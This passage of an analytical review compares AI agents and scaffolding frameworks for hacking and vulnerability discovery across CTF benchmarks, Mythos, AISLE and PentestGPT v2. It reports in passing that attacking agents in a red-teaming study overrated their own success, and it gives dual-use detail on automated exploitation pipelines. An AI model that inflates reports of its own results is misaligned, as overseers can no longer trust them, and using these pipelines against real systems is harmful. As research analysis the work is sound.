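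These ranks are less precise than they look, because GPT-5 solved only ten challenges across the three events. At ASIS it was in the top three for a third of the competition and then fell back. Anthropic reported a similar pattern for Claude in an invitation-only contest in June 2025. Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour, putting it in fourth place, but it solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th. The models quickly solved the challenges they could, and extra time helped them much less than it helped the human teams. A framework that made the model try different approaches might have helped once progress slowed, but neither group reports trying one.

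GPT-5 still had a little scaffolding. It used the software in ChatGPT and Codex, and a person sometimes carried messages between ChatGPT and the challenge, much as PentestGPT's operator had done, but did not supply a strategy. Reworr and colleagues also wrote that AI systems still needed scaffolding and human guidance to link single exploits into a whole campaign. That judgement was about the models of 2025 and much longer tasks than the ones GPT-5 solved.

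### RAND's re-test with Claude Code

The research organisation RAND has directly compared people using a chatbot with an agent working almost alone. The first study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI helped novices and people with technical experience with hacking challenges. According to RAND's later summary, participants had up to eight hours and the leading chatbots of August 2025, but AI produced no statistically significant improvement, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges.

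RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process hung. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

The models in the later study were newer, and they could run commands themselves instead of advising a person. Some of the improvement could come from the tool loop, because participants in the earlier study may have misapplied good advice or given up when a command failed. Running the 2025 models in Claude Code would have helped to separate the effect of the loop from that of the newer models. In one run, a model used progress that a different model had left on the target, so that run was not an independent solution, and its time and cost understate those of the whole task.

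Neither RAND nor Palisade ran a specialised framework on these challenges with the same model. Their results show that the plain agents did not need a framework for the tasks they solved, but not whether one would have helped. Suppose a plain agent solves eight of ten challenges. A framework with the same model might solve all ten, the same eight at half the cost, or only six because its planner interferes. Even if the plain agent solved all ten, a framework with a better planner might need one attempt where the plain agent needs five.

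### Claude Mythos Preview and its simple scaffold

The best-known argument about models and scaffolds began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. It concerns finding unknown flaws in source code, which is a different job from penetration testing, where the tester usually can't see the code.

Carlini and colleagues describe the scaffold as simple. They place a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, start Claude Code with Mythos, and give it a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asks it to find a security flaw. The model reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to check, and repeats these steps until it reports a flaw or concludes that there is none.

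Before this loop starts, a model ranks every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting flaws. Many agents then work in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the most promising. Afterwards, another Mythos agent checks whether each reported flaw is real and important. For memory errors, the team also uses a standard detector that reports when a program reads or writes outside its proper memory, so the model does not have to judge its own success.

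This setup is simpler than a framework like VulnBot but more complex than a single agent in a loop. The ranking does part of a planner's job, and the last agent acts as a checker. It also relies heavily on repetition. About a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw, along with several dozen other problems. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

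The strongest evidence that the model mattered comes from an experiment repeated with a newer model. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits, or working attacks, only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues re-ran the experiment with Mythos, it succeeded 181 times. Anthropic was describing its own product, but small differences in set-up are very unlikely to explain such a large gap.

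### AISLE's reply

AISLE sells an AI system that finds and repairs software flaws, and it runs that system on models from several companies. It therefore has a clear commercial interest in persuading people that the system matters more than the model. Its founder and chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, said in a reply to Anthropic that "the moat is the system, not the model."

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took two of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased and extracted the functions that contained them. He sent each function to eight small or cheap models in a single request, without tools or a loop. One flaw was in the file-sharing code of the operating system FreeBSD, where a program copies data into a space that may be too small for it. All eight models found it. The other flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, is much subtler and depends on how very large numbers wrap around.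 GPT-OSS-120b explained it fully, and another model explained it in part.

The prompts contained substantial hints. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester, points out that the OpenBSD prompt told the models to consider the wraparound. Fort acknowledges the hints and calls the results an upper bound on what these models would achieve in an independent search. He also says he did not test whether they could build a working exploit.

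A follow-up that Fort added two days after the announcement further weakens the FreeBSD result. A reader had noticed that one of the small models still reported a flaw in the corrected code, so Fort ran six models three times each on the corrected function. Only GPT-OSS-120b classified it as safe every time, and three of the six classified it as vulnerable every time. A model that labels all code vulnerable would get a perfect score on the original test, so finding the flaw in all eight cases is weak evidence of understanding.

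Fort answered that a good system filters out such mistakes, which may be true, but his experiment didn't include such a system. He had picked out the function himself, and finding the right function among thousands is a large part of the work. The test showed that some small models can explain a serious flaw when shown where it is.

### Later tests of the same flaws

Semgrep, a security company that sells code-scanning products, tried giving models less help. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports eight runs of each of five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. When given the whole file, no model correctly explained either the FreeBSD flaw or the OpenBSD flaw, although GPT-5.4 came close on FreeBSD twice. When given only the relevant function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both recognised the FreeBSD flaw in all eight runs, and Opus 4.6 was fully right about the OpenBSD flaw once and partly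 right seven times.

Dividing the file into pieces seems to have made a large difference. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the model plans how to split a file, then a separate agent examines each piece and can look at the rest of the code. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs this way, but missed it in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. GPT-5.4 missed it in all three of Vidoc's runs. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw every time, but neither fully reproduced the ones in FFmpeg and wolfSSL.

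For Opus 4.6, this is better evidence for AISLE's position than AISLE's own first test, because the model stayed the same and the procedure changed. But the results being compared come from two companies that used different prompts and tools. Vidoc also chose files it knew contained a flaw, graded its own results, and has a security product to sell. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also got different results with the same procedure, which is evidence that the model matters too.

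AISLE then built the system that its first test had lacked. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a scanner in which a model writes a briefing on every file, looks for flaws in it, and then reviews its own findings several times. The scanner has no agent loop and cannot run the code. Given the file with the FreeBSD flaw, GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's cheapest model, found the flaw in two of three runs, and it correctly did not flag the patched version in any of three runs.

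Fort also scanned about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own review. He examined the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants, and several were real bugs, including at least one that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. All the work, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost under $100 in model fees, not counting the human review. Fort does not claim that the scanner rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw, and he expects it to miss most of the complex flaws that AISLE's commercial system has found.

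An outside test shows how much work remained after the scan. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran Fort's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open models. Both missed the known flaw at first. Gemma then found it in all 17 repeated runs on the file containing it, so its first miss was bad luck. False alarms were a more persistent problem. Only one of the 30 findings from Gemma's first run was a real defect, and it was not the known flaw.

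clearbluejar then added one stage, in which the same model had to check whether an attacker could actually reach the suspicious code. This cut the 30 findings to five. The known flaw was not among the original 30, so clearbluejar submitted it separately, and it passed the new check five times out of five. Here an outside component clearly made a weak model more useful. Whether Mythos would benefit as much from the same check is unknown, particularly since it can already run a program to test its suspicions.

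In a later post, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort claims that AISLE's commercial system matches Mythos at finding unknown flaws, though not at writing exploits. He compares how many flaws each is publicly credited with finding. They have three each in FreeBSD, for example, and AISLE leads five to one in an OpenSSL security release of April 2026. The projects' maintainers confirmed the flaws. But the counts depend on where each company looked, for how long and with how many people, so we can't use them to separate the effect of the system from that of the model.

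Anthropic also uses human reviewers. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that by 22 May 2026, Mythos had found 23,019 possible flaws in 281 open-source projects. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. The rate for the remaining 21,119 could be considerably lower if the reviewers started with the most serious or convincing reports.

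## The same model with and without a framework

It is often hard to tell from published scores which framework has the best design, because the models or the tasks differ. Dhakal and colleagues give the example of AWE, a 2026 framework for web attacks. It solved less of the XBOW benchmark than MAPTA, a multi-agent system from 2025, but AWE ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and MAPTA on GPT-5. Another framework, Red-MIRROR, attempted only 50 selected challenges.

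As a formula, the architecture residual of a framework s is

Δₛ = Pₛ − Cₛ

where Pₛ is the share of tasks that the framework solved, and Cₛ is the share that a plain coding agent solved with the same model or the closest one available. The difference between two frameworks is then

P₂ − P₁ = (C₂ − C₁) + (Δ₂ − Δ₁)

Here C₂ − C₁ is the effect of the newer model on a plain agent, and Δ₂ − Δ₁ is the change in what the framework adds. MAPTA solved 76.9% of the XBOW benchmark with GPT-5, and PentestGPT v2, the 2026 version of PentestGPT, solved 85% with GPT-5.2, which is 8.1 points more. A plain agent improved by 12.5 points between the same two models, so what the framework adds fell by 4.4 points.

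### Three coding agents on the XBOW benchmark

The plain scores come from Dhakal and colleagues, who ran three general coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Pi, on all 104 challenges. Each agent worked in an isolated environment with the target's web address. It could use Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with many security tools, but it had no security-specific planner, agent roles, long-term memory or search procedure. With GPT-5, the agents used medium reasoning effort and could spend at most $0.75 per challenge. Each configuration ran through the benchmark twice.

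| Agent | Model and prompt | Solved in pass 1 | Solved in pass 2 | Average | Solved in either pass | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5, default prompt | 70 | 70 | 67.3% | 81 | $27.71 |
| OpenCode | GPT-5, default prompt | 57 | 54 | 53.4% | 67 | $11.93 |
| Pi | GPT-5, default prompt | 58 | 46 | 50.0% | 65 | $12.00 |
| Codex | GPT-5, detailed security prompt | 64 | 58 | 58.7% | 68 | $32.81 |
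| Codex | GPT-5, whole-system security prompt | 60 | 68 | 61.5% | 75 | $32.28 |
| Codex | GPT-5.2, default prompt | 84 | 82 | 79.8% | 92 | $50.49 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5, default prompt | 96 | 96 | 92.3% | 99 | $69.53 |

With GPT-5, Codex averaged 14 points more than OpenCode and 17 more than Pi. OpenCode and Pi stopped exploring earlier on many failed attempts, which kept their costs down but gave them fewer chances to recover from a failed approach. Much of Codex's lead disappears at similar cost. Two passes by OpenCode cost $23.86 and together solved 67 challenges, while one pass by Codex cost $27.71 and solved 70.

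Both security prompts lowered Codex's average, by nine and six points, and raised its costs by about a sixth. With the whole-system prompt, Codex made 31% more tool calls than with its default prompt but solved fewer challenges. The test covered only two security prompts, so a different one might still help. But the results show that expert instructions can make a reasoning model perform worse, and long instructions of this kind are a standard part of specialised frameworks.

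Newer models helped far more. Codex gained 25 points when its model changed from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, improving in all twelve listed categories of flaw. Dhakal and colleagues also raised the spending limit, to $1.50 per challenge for GPT-5.2 and $5 for GPT-5.5, but the extra money explains little of the gain. GPT-5.5 solved 89 challenges for $0.75 or less each, while GPT-5 solved only 81 in two passes combined.

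### What MAPTA and PentestGPT v2 add

Dhakal and colleagues used Codex as the plain agent because it scored best, and compared its results with the published results of the two frameworks.

| Framework | Model | Framework's score | Plain Codex, average pass | Residual | Plain Codex, either of two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPTA | GPT-5 | 76.9% | 67.3% | 9.6 points | 77.9% |
| PentestGPT v2 | GPT-5.2 | 85.0% | 79.8% | 5.2 points | 88.5% |

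On their own scale, a residual of up to five points means the two systems are practically comparable, five to 15 points means the framework may be helping, and more than 15 means it has a substantial advantage. PentestGPT v2 barely reaches the middle band, and does so with the best of three runs. Deng and colleagues give its mean score as 83%, which reduces the residual to 3.2 points, in the lowest band.

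Gaps this small can arise by chance. Between Codex's two GPT-5 passes, 22 challenges changed outcome. If attempts are independent, the difference between two single runs of the same agent has a standard deviation of about √22, or 4.7 challenges. MAPTA solved ten more challenges than Codex, more than twice that, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Chance could easily produce PentestGPT v2's average lead of about three challenges.

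The reasoning setting also affects the score. PentestGPT v2 scored 85% using GPT-5.2 with thinking mode on, but 76% with it off, which is lower than plain Codex. A fair comparison would need Codex and the framework to use the same model and the same amount of reasoning.

MAPTA spent an average of $0.206 per challenge, 23% less than Codex with GPT-5. Two passes by Codex solved 81 challenges, against MAPTA's 80, but they cost $55, while MAPTA's run cost $21. An operator who knew which attempts had failed could retry only those, which would reduce the Codex bill to about $41, by a rough estimate from the average costs of successes and failures. That is still almost twice MAPTA's bill. MAPTA's design therefore seems valuable where money or the number of attempts is limited.

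The cost figures for PentestGPT v2 are harder to compare because its $0.18 per challenge is a median, while the $0.486 for Codex with GPT-5.2 is a mean, which failures raised a great deal. Codex spent an average of $0.247 on successes and $1.429 on failures. Since most attempts succeeded, its median was probably much closer to the cost of a success. Dhakal and colleagues also recalculated the GPT-5.2 costs from token counts afterwards, because their software had used a provisional price to enforce the spending limit.

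They did not rerun either framework, so differences in test conditions could account for some of each remaining gap in scores. All their plain runs used OpenAI models, which may work better with Codex than with the other coding agents because OpenAI also makes Codex. They suggest that better memory, search, verification or browser control could explain what the frameworks add, but subtracting one total score from another can't show which of these helped.

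### Five older frameworks with newer models

In the 2026 PentestGPT paper, Deng and colleagues compared the original PentestGPT, AutoPT, PentestAgent, VulnBot and Cochise, which Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito designed for Active Directory networks. They ran each framework with the same models and reported the best of three trials for each pairing of framework and model. The table shows their results with GPT-4o, which is from the generation of models that most of these frameworks were built for, and with GPT-5.

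| Framework | XBOW, GPT-4o | XBOW, GPT-5 | 13 machines, GPT-4o | 13 machines, GPT-5 | GOAD, GPT-4o | GOAD, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 27% | 42% | 5 | 7 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| AutoPT | 28% | 40% | 4 | 7 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| PentestAgent | 34% | 49% | 6 | 7 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| VulnBot | 39% | 45% | 6 | 8 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Cochise | 34% | 43% | 4 | 4 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

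Deng and colleagues argue that frameworks perform more alike as models improve, because they compensate for weaknesses that better models no longer have. On the XBOW benchmark, the best framework's relative lead over the worst fell by about half, from 44% with GPT-4o to 22.5% with GPT-5.

In percentage points, though, the gap only fell from 12 to nine. About two-thirds of the fall in the relative spread comes from dividing by a higher number, because the lowest score rose from 27% to 40%. Even if the gap had stayed at 12 points, the relative spread would have dropped to 30%. There is almost no convergence in failure rates. The best framework had 16% fewer failures than the worst with GPT-4o and 15% fewer with GPT-5.

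The five scores did move somewhat closer together, with their standard deviation falling from 4.4 to 3.1 points. But this is weak evidence for a trend, because scores typically vary by about two points from one trial to the next. The trend also doesn't continue in later runs with GPT-5.2 in thinking mode, where the four frameworks other than Cochise scored between 50% and 61%. That 11-point gap is nearly as wide as the one with GPT-4o.

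Deng and colleagues say that the gap on the 13 practice machines shrank from two machines to one, but their range for GPT-5, seven to eight machines, leaves out Cochise, which took full control of only four. With Cochise included, the gap widened from two machines to four. Leaving it out could be justified because it is a specialist tool used outside its speciality, but then it should not count towards convergence on the XBOW benchmark either. On GOAD, the gap was one machine with each model.

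The changes in ranking don't fit the explanation very well. PentestAgent, whose main feature is retrieving documents about tools and attacks, gained 15 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5 and overtook VulnBot, which gained only six. It also led the older frameworks on the XBOW benchmark with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. If retrieval were useful only for weak models, PentestAgent should have lost its advantage as models learned more about security. The experiment did not test retrieval separately, though, so other parts of PentestAgent may be responsible for its results.

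### How plain is a plain agent?

The older frameworks could all score the same and still do worse than a plain agent, so even complete convergence would not show whether they helped. With GPT-5, they scored 40–49% on the XBOW benchmark, and plain Codex averaged 67.3%, so their residuals are between −18 and −27 points. OpenCode and Pi also averaged more than the best older framework, though Pi did so by only a point.

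The two laboratories did not measure the same thing, so this comparison is not strong evidence against the older frameworks. Deng and colleagues also tested a bare agent with direct access to a command line, simple prompting, and a history that drops the oldest text when it gets too long. With GPT-5.2, this agent solved 54% of the XBOW benchmark, while Codex solved 79.8% in the experiment by Dhakal and colleagues. Every framework's residual therefore changes by 26 points depending on which of the two is used as the plain agent.

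| Framework, with GPT-5.2 in thinking mode | XBOW score | Residual against the bare agent (54%) | Residual against plain Codex (79.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPT | 50% | −4 | −30 |
| PentestGPT | 53% | −1 | −27 |
| VulnBot | 56% | +2 | −24 |
| PentestAgent | 61% | +7 | −19 |
| PentestGPT v2 | 85% | +31 | +5 |

PentestGPT v2 has either a huge or a small advantage over a bare agent, depending on which bare agent is the baseline. The older frameworks add little over either one. Even against the weaker bare agent, they add at most seven points on the XBOW benchmark. On the 13 machines, that agent took control of eight, and the older frameworks took between seven and nine. On GOAD, the bare agent compromised two machines, and none of the older frameworks compromised more. This is probably the best evidence that the frameworks of 2023 to early 2025 have become obsolete, because it comes from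 a single laboratory that used the same model throughout.

The test is imperfect because Deng and colleagues used the published code with default settings, and the original developers might have got better results. Prompts written for GPT-4 can also hold back a reasoning model, as o1's failures in AutoPenBench suggest, so a revised version of VulnBot or PentestAgent could well do better. But someone who downloads one of these systems today and connects it to a reasoning model will probably get roughly the results in the table.

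Several differences in method could contribute to the 26-point gap between the bare agent and Codex:

- **Scoring.** The Codex figure is an average of two passes. Deng and colleagues' main scores for PentestGPT v2 are the best of three runs, which would tend to narrow the gap.
- **Targets.** Some of the challenges that Dhakal and colleagues repaired may have been broken in the other laboratory. But PentestGPT v2 solved 91% there with Claude Opus 4.5, so at most nine or ten challenges can have been impossible. That leaves at least 16 points to explain.
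- **Persistence.** Codex made an average of about 33 tool calls per attempt with GPT-5.2. The baseline systems in the other laboratory made a median of 15.6 calls to the model per challenge. These are different measures, but they suggest that Codex kept trying for longer.
- **Software.** Codex comes with its maker's instructions and editing tools, and OpenAI develops it alongside the model. The bare agent had only a command line and simple prompts.

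The bare agent's shortened history is a less likely cause, because solutions on the XBOW benchmark are so short that an agent should rarely need information from much earlier in a run.

On the XBOW benchmark, the quality of a plain agent's general machinery therefore seems to matter more than anything PentestGPT v2 adds. Researchers who build a framework have much more reason to improve their own system than the baseline, so a large lead over a home-made plain agent deserves some suspicion. A maintained coding agent is a much harder baseline to beat.

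### The ceiling effect

MAPTA's residual was 9.6 points with GPT-5 and PentestGPT v2's was 5.2 points with GPT-5.2, which might suggest that frameworks lose about half their value with a single model update. But the plain agent had also left less room for improvement, since a residual can never exceed 100 − C. We can correct for this by asking what share of the plain agent's failures the framework removed:

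r = Δ / (100 − C)

For MAPTA, r is 9.6 / 32.7, or about 29%. For PentestGPT v2, it is 5.2 / 20.2, or about 26%, so the two frameworks contribute almost equally on this measure. If a framework always removed 29% of a plain agent's failures, its residual would be 9.6 points with GPT-5, 5.9 with GPT-5.2 and 2.3 with GPT-5.5. A shrinking gap in points could therefore mean that frameworks are becoming obsolete, or that they are as effective as before but the benchmark has fewer tasks that newer models find hard.

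The two percentages are only suggestive, because they come from different frameworks and can't show how either framework's benefit changed with the model. The apparent stability also depends on using PentestGPT v2's best run. If its mean of 83% is used instead, the share of failures it removed falls to 16%. A proper test would run the same framework and the same plain agent with several generations of models, many times each.

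The share of failures removed is also a problematic measure when an agent already solves nearly every challenge. Codex with GPT-5.5 failed only eight challenges per pass, so solving one more would count as a 12.5% reduction in failures. The last few failures may also differ from the rest, for example because the challenges are faulty and no agent could solve them. An operator who cares about the total number of flaws found would be right to see a gain of two challenges as small, even if it removed a large share of the failures.

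Harder tests would leave more room to see a difference. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* tests models as autonomous agents on 100 private web applications and programming interfaces, each of which counts as solved only if the model completes four stages. In late November 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, had solved 22. A framework that removed 29% of the failures there would add 23 points and double the score. But BB Arena ranks models and does not compare frameworks with plain agents.

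### Security companies' evidence for the harness

Several reports from 2026 attribute a much larger effect to the harness. *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) describes a Lasso Security study that found harnesses could influence attack performance as much as the model. According to TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model* (2026), Lasso ran five models in two general-purpose harnesses, LangChain's deepagents and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. Each combination made 100 attempts to get simulated AI applications to reveal secrets or produce harmful content.

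Averaged over all the models, the two harnesses performed almost identically. The most striking difference was for Kimi K2.6, which succeeded 22 times in deepagents and once in the Claude Agent SDK. The SDK uses Anthropic's message format, so Lasso needed translation software to connect it to other companies' models. In this setup, Kimi's attacks stopped after an average of one turn, instead of 14.3. This shows that a bad connection between model and harness can make an agent fail, but it isn't evidence about the quality of a plan or an attack strategy.

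Message format also affected GPT-5.4, as a content filter blocked about 20 of its attacks from deepagents but none of the equivalent attacks from the SDK. Neither harness was a specialised hacking framework, and the agents used a single tool to send messages to an AI application instead of breaking into a network. Lasso's experiment therefore suggests that general scaffolding matters, but it did not test whether security-specific planning helps further.

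ReversingLabs' *Why the smartest LLMs are not-so-smart pen testers* goes further and claims that performance depends far more on the system around the model than on the model. Its evidence is a study by Ridge Security, a company that sells automated penetration testing. Ridge ran 96 tests of eight models on deliberately vulnerable targets, but it used its own harness in every test, so the study cannot measure the harness's effect.

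If anything, Ridge's results show that the model matters. With the harness fixed, coverage was 77% for Grok 4.5, 63% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 52% for Gemini 3 Flash. Cost varied even more, from $217 per run for Opus 4.6 to $5.42 for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures are a good reason not to choose a model by its general ranking alone, which is roughly what Ridge's president, Lydia Zhang, concludes. They don't support the stronger claim about the system around the model.

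A few months earlier, Ridge Security's *Agentic AI Pentest Showdown* (2026) had compared the company's own framework, RidgeGen, with two others, Shannon and Strix, on a single practice web application with 110 challenges. The company's *Why your agentic AI pentester is probably just a fancy scanner* reports that Shannon produced 27 findings but had evidence for only ten, while Strix produced six and had evidence for all of them. The difference suggests that frameworks vary a lot in how strictly they check their own work. But this was a vendor's test of its competitors on one target, and it compared frameworks with one another, not with a plain agent.

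Checking results matters in any such comparison because agents judge their own success poorly. TechTalks reports that in Lasso's study, letting the attacking agents grade themselves would have given a success rate of about 42%, when the true rate was 25%. Counting unverified findings would therefore favour whichever system made the most confident claims. Benchmarks with hidden flags avoid this problem.

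HackerSec's *Benchmark YAGA vs standalone LLMs* compares six models with and without YAGA, HackerSec's own multi-agent framework, across 248 scenarios. It reports that every model scored at least 40 points higher inside YAGA, where the best and worst models were only 7.5 points apart. If the isolated models had an agent loop as good as Codex's, the gain from YAGA would be the strongest result yet in favour of frameworks. If they had only a basic loop, or could not run commands at all, most of the gain could come from ordinary scaffolding. The 7.5-point difference also understates how much models matter over time, because all six were recent and near the top of the field. On the XBOW benchmark, plain Codex gained 25 points from a change of model.

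*Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks*, a larger academic comparison, attributes more to the working environment. It tested ten models on all 200 challenges of NYU CTF Bench, using an extended version of the D-CIPHER framework, and identifies the choice of model and the tools in the environment as the main influences on performance. The environment was a Kali Linux system with over 100 security tools preinstalled. A plain agent can have that too, as Codex did in the XBOW experiment, so the finding supports giving agents good tools more than it supports making them elaborate.

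### What happens when programmers swap harnesses

Research on programming agents offers better-controlled tests of general scaffolding. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands, on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, success rates differed between harnesses by zero to eight points, and only the largest gap was borderline statistically significant. The size of that gap is slightly uncertain, because the paper's breakdown of failures lists fewer successes for some model-harness combinations, which would make it ten points.

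OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, although it took only slightly more turns. Some of this gap may come from how tokens were counted, which Vats and Golev mention as a possible factor. Goose's totals work out at roughly 750 tokens per turn, which is suspiciously low for an agent that has to send the model its instructions, tool descriptions and history each time. The true gap is probably still large, but 40-fold is best read as an upper estimate.

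They ran each combination only once, so they could not tell how much of the difference in success rates was luck. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) reran unchanged combinations and compared the differences between harnesses with the variation between runs. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, mainly on repairs to real software projects. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching to another harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the original harness.

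Mini-SWE-agent is very close to the plain tool loop, with a single command-line tool and nothing to manage its history. Claude Code has a long set of instructions, several specialised tools and automatic summaries. On 445 programming tasks, the two differed by an average of only 0.2 points across four models, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

Some pairs of model and harness were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored eight to nine points lower than the other two harnesses on the larger set, apparently because it did not continue answers that had reached the length limit. But it scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks when both ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Liu and Han conclude that the best harness depends on the model. Codex's 14-point lead over OpenCode on the XBOW benchmark may also be specific to the models, since that test used only OpenAI's.

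Liu and Han also cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. As with Kimi's collapse in the Lasso test, a very low score for a harness may reflect poor integration. Poor integration could also have lowered the scores of the older hacking frameworks that Deng and colleagues connected to GPT-5, and of their bare agent.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), another programming benchmark, estimates how much the task, model and scaffold each affect success. Across 642 tasks with three models and three scaffolds, the task accounted for 32% of the variation in success, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. The scaffold again had more effect on cost. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, though GLM-5.3 used about the same number in every scaffold. Failed runs typically produced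 1.6 to 2 times as much text as successful ones, which is consistent with the high cost of Codex's failed runs on the XBOW benchmark. A hacking framework that stopped hopeless attempts early could therefore save a lot of money, even if it solved no more challenges.

None of these programming studies included a planner or search procedure designed for hacking, so they cannot rule out a benefit from one. Detecting that benefit may take a large experiment. Liu and Han estimate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a difference of a dozen points only about half the time, and that 445 tasks would detect a five-point difference four times in five. The XBOW benchmark has 104 tasks, so a framework that is really five points better than Codex could easily appear no better if each were run only once.

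## Planning and search done outside the model

PentestGPT v2 did far better than the older frameworks when all ran on GPT-5.2. Its designers, Deng and colleagues, credit a planner that estimates how hard each line of attack will be. Their argument starts from 200 failed runs they collected, 40 from each of the five older frameworks. Two researchers independently classified what had gone wrong.

In a Type A failure, the agent has a sensible idea but can't carry it out, for example because it lacks a tool or gets a command wrong. In a Type B failure, the agent has already used its tools successfully in the same run but searches badly or loses track of what it has found.

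| Type | What went wrong | Share of the 200 runs |
|---|---|---|
| A | Missing tool or faulty command | 26% |
| A | Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| B | Forgot earlier findings | 18% |
| B | Committed to one path too early | 16% |
| B | Kept gathering information without acting on it | 12% |
| B | Completed single steps but failed to connect them | 12% |

Ordinary engineering reduces Type A failures. When Deng and colleagues gave the original PentestGPT better documentation for its tools, its score on the XBOW benchmark rose from 27% to 38%. Across the frameworks, better tools resolved 68% of the failures on XBOW but left 79% unresolved on GOAD, where the attacks are longer.

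Deng and colleagues attribute all the Type B failures to agents' inability to judge how hard a path is while they are following it. An agent that can't tell whether a path needs three more steps or 30 may stay on it indefinitely. It may also keep scanning because it can't tell when it has enough information. This is the problem they expect to persist even as models improve.

That prediction does not follow from their experiment, which changed the tools and not the model. Type B failures could persist with better tools and still disappear with a better model. The frameworks ran on models from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but Deng and colleagues do not break down the failures by model, so we can't tell whether the Type B share was already falling. These failures also probably don't all have the same cause. An agent that has forgotten a password needs the password back, and a good estimate of difficulty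 would at most warn it that its history was getting too long. Deng and colleagues do report that adding difficulty assessment cut the rate of Type B failures from 58% to 27% and left Type A unchanged, but they don't say which agents or tasks this result came from.

Research on programming agents gives some independent support for the premise that models judge difficulty badly. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate the chance that an agent running on the same model would complete each of 100 software repairs. When GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed the finished repairs, it gave them an average 73% chance of being correct, but only 35% were. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77%, but the true figure was 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% when it was 27%.

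A planner could still use an overconfident model's estimates if they were higher for easy tasks than for hard ones. But the estimates GPT-5.2-Codex made before starting work ranked a task it would complete above one it would fail only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Estimates made during a run were mostly no better. Opus became less confident as it worked in 97% of runs, and its confidence fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones.

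### How PentestGPT v2 chooses a path

PentestGPT v2 is a single agent that stores its plan in a tree outside the model. The original PentestGPT had the model rewrite its task tree as text, but in v2 ordinary code maintains the tree, so the model can't accidentally damage it. The target is at the root, and every other entry is a fact the agent has discovered, an untested idea, or an action with its result.

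Each untested idea has a promise score P between 0 and 1, which starts as the model's estimate of the chance that the idea will lead to a successful attack. After an action, the code changes the score to 0.7 times its old value plus 0.3 times the result, where a success counts as 1, a partial success as 0.5 and a failure as 0.1. It also updates the scores further up the branch.

The planner then estimates difficulty from four signals:

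- **Horizon (H)** is the number of steps still to go, as estimated by the model. In a pilot study on 50 GOAD runs, these estimates were off by 4.2 steps on average, but they put paths in roughly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 is perfect). The code therefore rescales them so that the shortest active branch gets 0 and the longest gets 1.
- **Evidence (E)** is the average strength of the findings along the path. A working password scores 1.0, a confirmed flaw with a known exploit 0.8, a software version with known flaws 0.5, and a guess 0.3.
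- **Context load (C)** is the fraction of the model's input limit that is already full.
- **Success rate (S)** is the share of attempts on the branch that worked, with a small adjustment so that one early failure doesn't reduce it to zero.

The task difficulty index D combines them:

D = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)

To choose the next branch, the planner calculates a score U for each one and takes the highest:

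U = P + √2 × √(ln N / n) − 0.5D

Here N is the total number of actions so far and n is the number on this branch. The middle term is larger for branches that the agent has rarely tried, so the agent eventually returns to them. Programs that play board games use the same rule, known as an upper confidence bound, to decide which moves to examine. Deng and colleagues added the last term, which lowers the score of difficult branches.

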